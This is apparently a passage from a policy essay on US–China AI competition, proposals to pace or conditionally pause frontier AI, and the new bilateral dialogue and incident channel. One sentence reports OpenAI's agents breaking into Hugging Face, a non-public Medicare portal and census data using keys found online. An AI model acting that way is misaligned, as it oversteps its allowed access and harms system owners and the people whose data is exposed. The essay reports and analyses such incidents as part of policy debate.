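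Amodei wants an extra year or two, but estimates that the lead over Chinese models is usually six to 12 months. Democracies would therefore have to widen their lead, or China would have to slow down too. He prefers widening the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he also raised the idea of a global pause, but called an agreement on one "unlikely".

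### Two objections

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research institute, doubts that any lead would count as large enough for the United States to slow down. Several people she met on a trip to Washington told her that stronger export controls would let the United States get further ahead and feel more comfortable about slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that the answer was "the larger, the better".

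Benchmarks have shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people still say that China is catching up. Qian thinks they do so by pointing to other advantages whenever the benchmarks are reassuring:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for missing chips.
- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
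- **Data.** Chinese and American labs mostly pre-train on the same, largely Western, internet. Surveillance data isn't easily turned into the specialised material that post-training needs.

If Qian is right, "get ahead first" can block regulation indefinitely, because there will always be another advantage to worry about.

Her objection is stronger against Trump than against Amodei. Trump opposes any slowdown that might cost the country its lead, so he has no reason to say how large a lead would change his mind. Amodei has delayed a model by six weeks and asked Congress for a waiting period of fixed length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that by November Amodei was also saying the American advantage was already big enough for reasonable precautions. But in September Amodei had written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible",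 which doesn't specify how large a lead is enough.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a country cannot gain a lasting lead in AI by giving up safety rules, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It adds that clear rules often help innovation because companies and investors know what to expect. Most importantly, it argues that weak rules directly damage national security, first by giving adversaries tools for information warfare, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by letting companies deploy AI that no one can control.

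The first of these points now looks weak. Chinese models were still about half a year behind in autumn 2026, although earlier figures had suggested the gap might close. Each American model loses its advantage within months, but by then there is usually a better American model. The argument about security has held up better. A larger lead over China would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, getting into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia, or pulling American census data with keys they had found online.

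Qian and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* both oppose using China as an excuse to avoid regulation, but Qian argues that the American lead is sturdier than people think, while the paper argues that no lead lasts. Amodei agrees with the paper more than its title might suggest. He also wants more regulation, and disagrees mainly about how much the risk of a Chinese lead should limit it.

### Whether a slowdown would use up the lead

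Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese labs would maintain their pace if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they probably wouldn't, because they benefit from following close behind American labs. They distil American models, copy methods that American labs have already tested, and buy the same specialised training data for less. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

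If so, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. If American labs finish their models but release them six months later, Chinese labs have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. If American labs limit the computing power they use for research, their progress slows and they lose part of their lead. According to the article, they probably wouldn't lose all of it, partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, and Chinese labs are short of chips.

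Measuring the American lead in months may also be misleading. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China uses half a unit for research and development, the United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times China's remaining half unit. American labs could then keep pace with Chinese research while using most of their chips for safety, security and ordinary customers.

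Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. An American lab that used up its lead could therefore probably regain it. But this argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and it would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The 1.9 figure is rough because no one has measured how much faster AI research goes with more chips.

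The consequences of China catching up also matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei's limit can be a little flexible if a country can recover from falling three months behind. But if self-improving AI would make a three-month lead permanent, exceeding the limit even slightly could be disastrous. People who expect a permanent lead have the most reason to respect the limit, but they are often also the most worried about losing control of the AI.

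Most of this disagreement concerns slowdowns of a year or more. A delay of a few weeks or months is shorter than every published estimate of the American lead over China, so competition with China isn't a convincing reason to refuse one. Whether it is a convincing reason to refuse a coordinated delay of a year depends mainly on how much Chinese labs rely on American models, and estimates of that are still rough.

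### What Chinese officials and developers have said

Chinese officials warned about an AI race well before Amodei's essay. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that disorderly competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore until it arrives. That August, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also warned against disorderly competition in AI, but he was mainly worried about provinces copying each other's investments. A government can oppose such duplication and still want its companies to catch up with American ones.

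The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reacted with hostility to Amodei's call, describing it as an attempt "to curb China’s Al development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about monopoly in criticizing the November proposals. He said that regulating frontier labs would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out.

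The Global Times has an interest in attacking export controls, but its complaint has some basis. Amodei asks American companies to slow down voluntarily, while he wants the American government to use export controls to slow Chinese companies. If Moonshot trained its next model more slowly, it would lose ground to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and nothing in his proposal would get it more chips in return. Chinese companies therefore have little reason to join a plan meant to keep the American lead as large as possible.

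Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal soon after he published it, but no leading Chinese developer appears to have responded publicly. The closest statement to a response came eight months before the proposal, when Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that fear mustn't stop progress. The Chinese developers' silence is weak evidence of what they think, because founders of Chinese AI companies have good reason to avoid taking a public position on a dispute between Washington and Beijing before their government does.

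### Looking for an effect on Chinese safety work

No public evidence shows that a Chinese company has weakened a safety practice because of American competition. Such evidence could be a dated plan that a company shortened after an American release, or an employee's account of seeing a test cancelled.

DeepSeek is the closest case to a Chinese company skipping safety work because of American competition. It released V3.2 in December 2025, seemingly without safety tests, but this was months before Anthropic's Mythos reportedly frightened it into raising outside money. Nobody has linked the missing tests to an American rival, and they could equally be due to competition from Alibaba, a small staff or a lack of interest.

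At the World AI Conference, Graylin and colleagues heard the claim that labs short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety. This claim concerns American policy rather than American products. It is plausible for expensive work, such as long tests of agents or retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, but much less plausible for basic tests.

If a lab asks its model 100,000 questions and gets 10,000 tokens for each, the model produces a billion tokens. Producing a token takes roughly a third of the calculations needed to train on one, so the test would take about 0.001% of the calculations Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even a test a thousand times as large would take only about 1% of those calculations.

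The known changes of late 2026 were both towards more caution. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot introduced limits on cyberattacks. Both companies may have been influenced by Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos from the public that spring, but it is just as likely that they feared what their own models could do in China.

### What a conditional pause needs

A *conditional pause* is a promise to stop if others stop too. In principle, it removes the main objection to stopping, which is that whoever stops will fall behind. For it to work, the parties need to agree on what triggers the pause, start it in a way that doesn't favour one side, and be able to check that everyone has stopped.

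Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to define a trigger. The company has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. If the effective scale of AI training would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth. But if other sources of progress were slowing down, AI could be doing much of the research without any overall acceleration, and Anthropic decided in July that this wouldn't count. The United States and China would have to agree on many such questions.

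What triggers a pause also affects who gains from it. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and each agrees to stop when its model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The American lab reaches that point in January and stops, while the Chinese lab continues until it catches up in July. If the pause then ends for both on the same day, the American lab has lost its lead. If both labs instead stop on the same date in January, the gap stays at six months. The United States would therefore prefer a pause that starts on a set date, while China would prefer one that starts at a set level of capability.

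Competing companies may also break the law if they agree to hold back products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. His proposed waiting period avoids part of this problem because a law would impose it on every American frontier developer and it would run separately for each new model, though the law wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

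Verification is probably the hardest part. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI has promised to let evaluators in as well, so the idea could work among American companies. Beijing seems unlikely to let American evaluators work inside DeepSeek, since it already restricts foreign travel by some of the company's staff. Each country could use its own evaluators and share the results, but it would then have to trust the other country's results.

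A pause in releases is easier to check than a pause in training, because releases are public. But a lab can keep training in secret and release a much stronger model on the first day after the pause. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is already a kind of conditional pause. It requires strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

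### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have started to talk about some of these problems, though not about a pause. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that both sides then confirmed that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

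Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments can support that without giving up anything in their own competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That might make the talks easier, but it would exclude from them the American policy that restricts Chinese developers most.

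Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that the talks would also help Washington learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Although this is a good reason for Washington to attend, it also gives Beijing a reason to say less.

The talks resumed in September as part of consultations on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", standard diplomatic language that reveals little. At a summit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. According to a Hungarian news report, Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), they had already discussed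 a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the next round was due in November.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

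Reporting accidents is easier to agree on than a pause, because a government can do it without slowing its companies down. Such reporting could help with a pause later, since both depend on shared definitions and on companies reporting to their governments. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

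By November Bessent was describing a broader agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If the two countries adopted the same tests, Chinese and American companies would have a common way to show that a model was safe, and the tests could provide a trigger for a conditional pause. But exchanging methods doesn't require anyone to use them, and the dialogue places no duties on companies.

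Bessent also said that the governments were still setting up the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or to have published any results from a November round.
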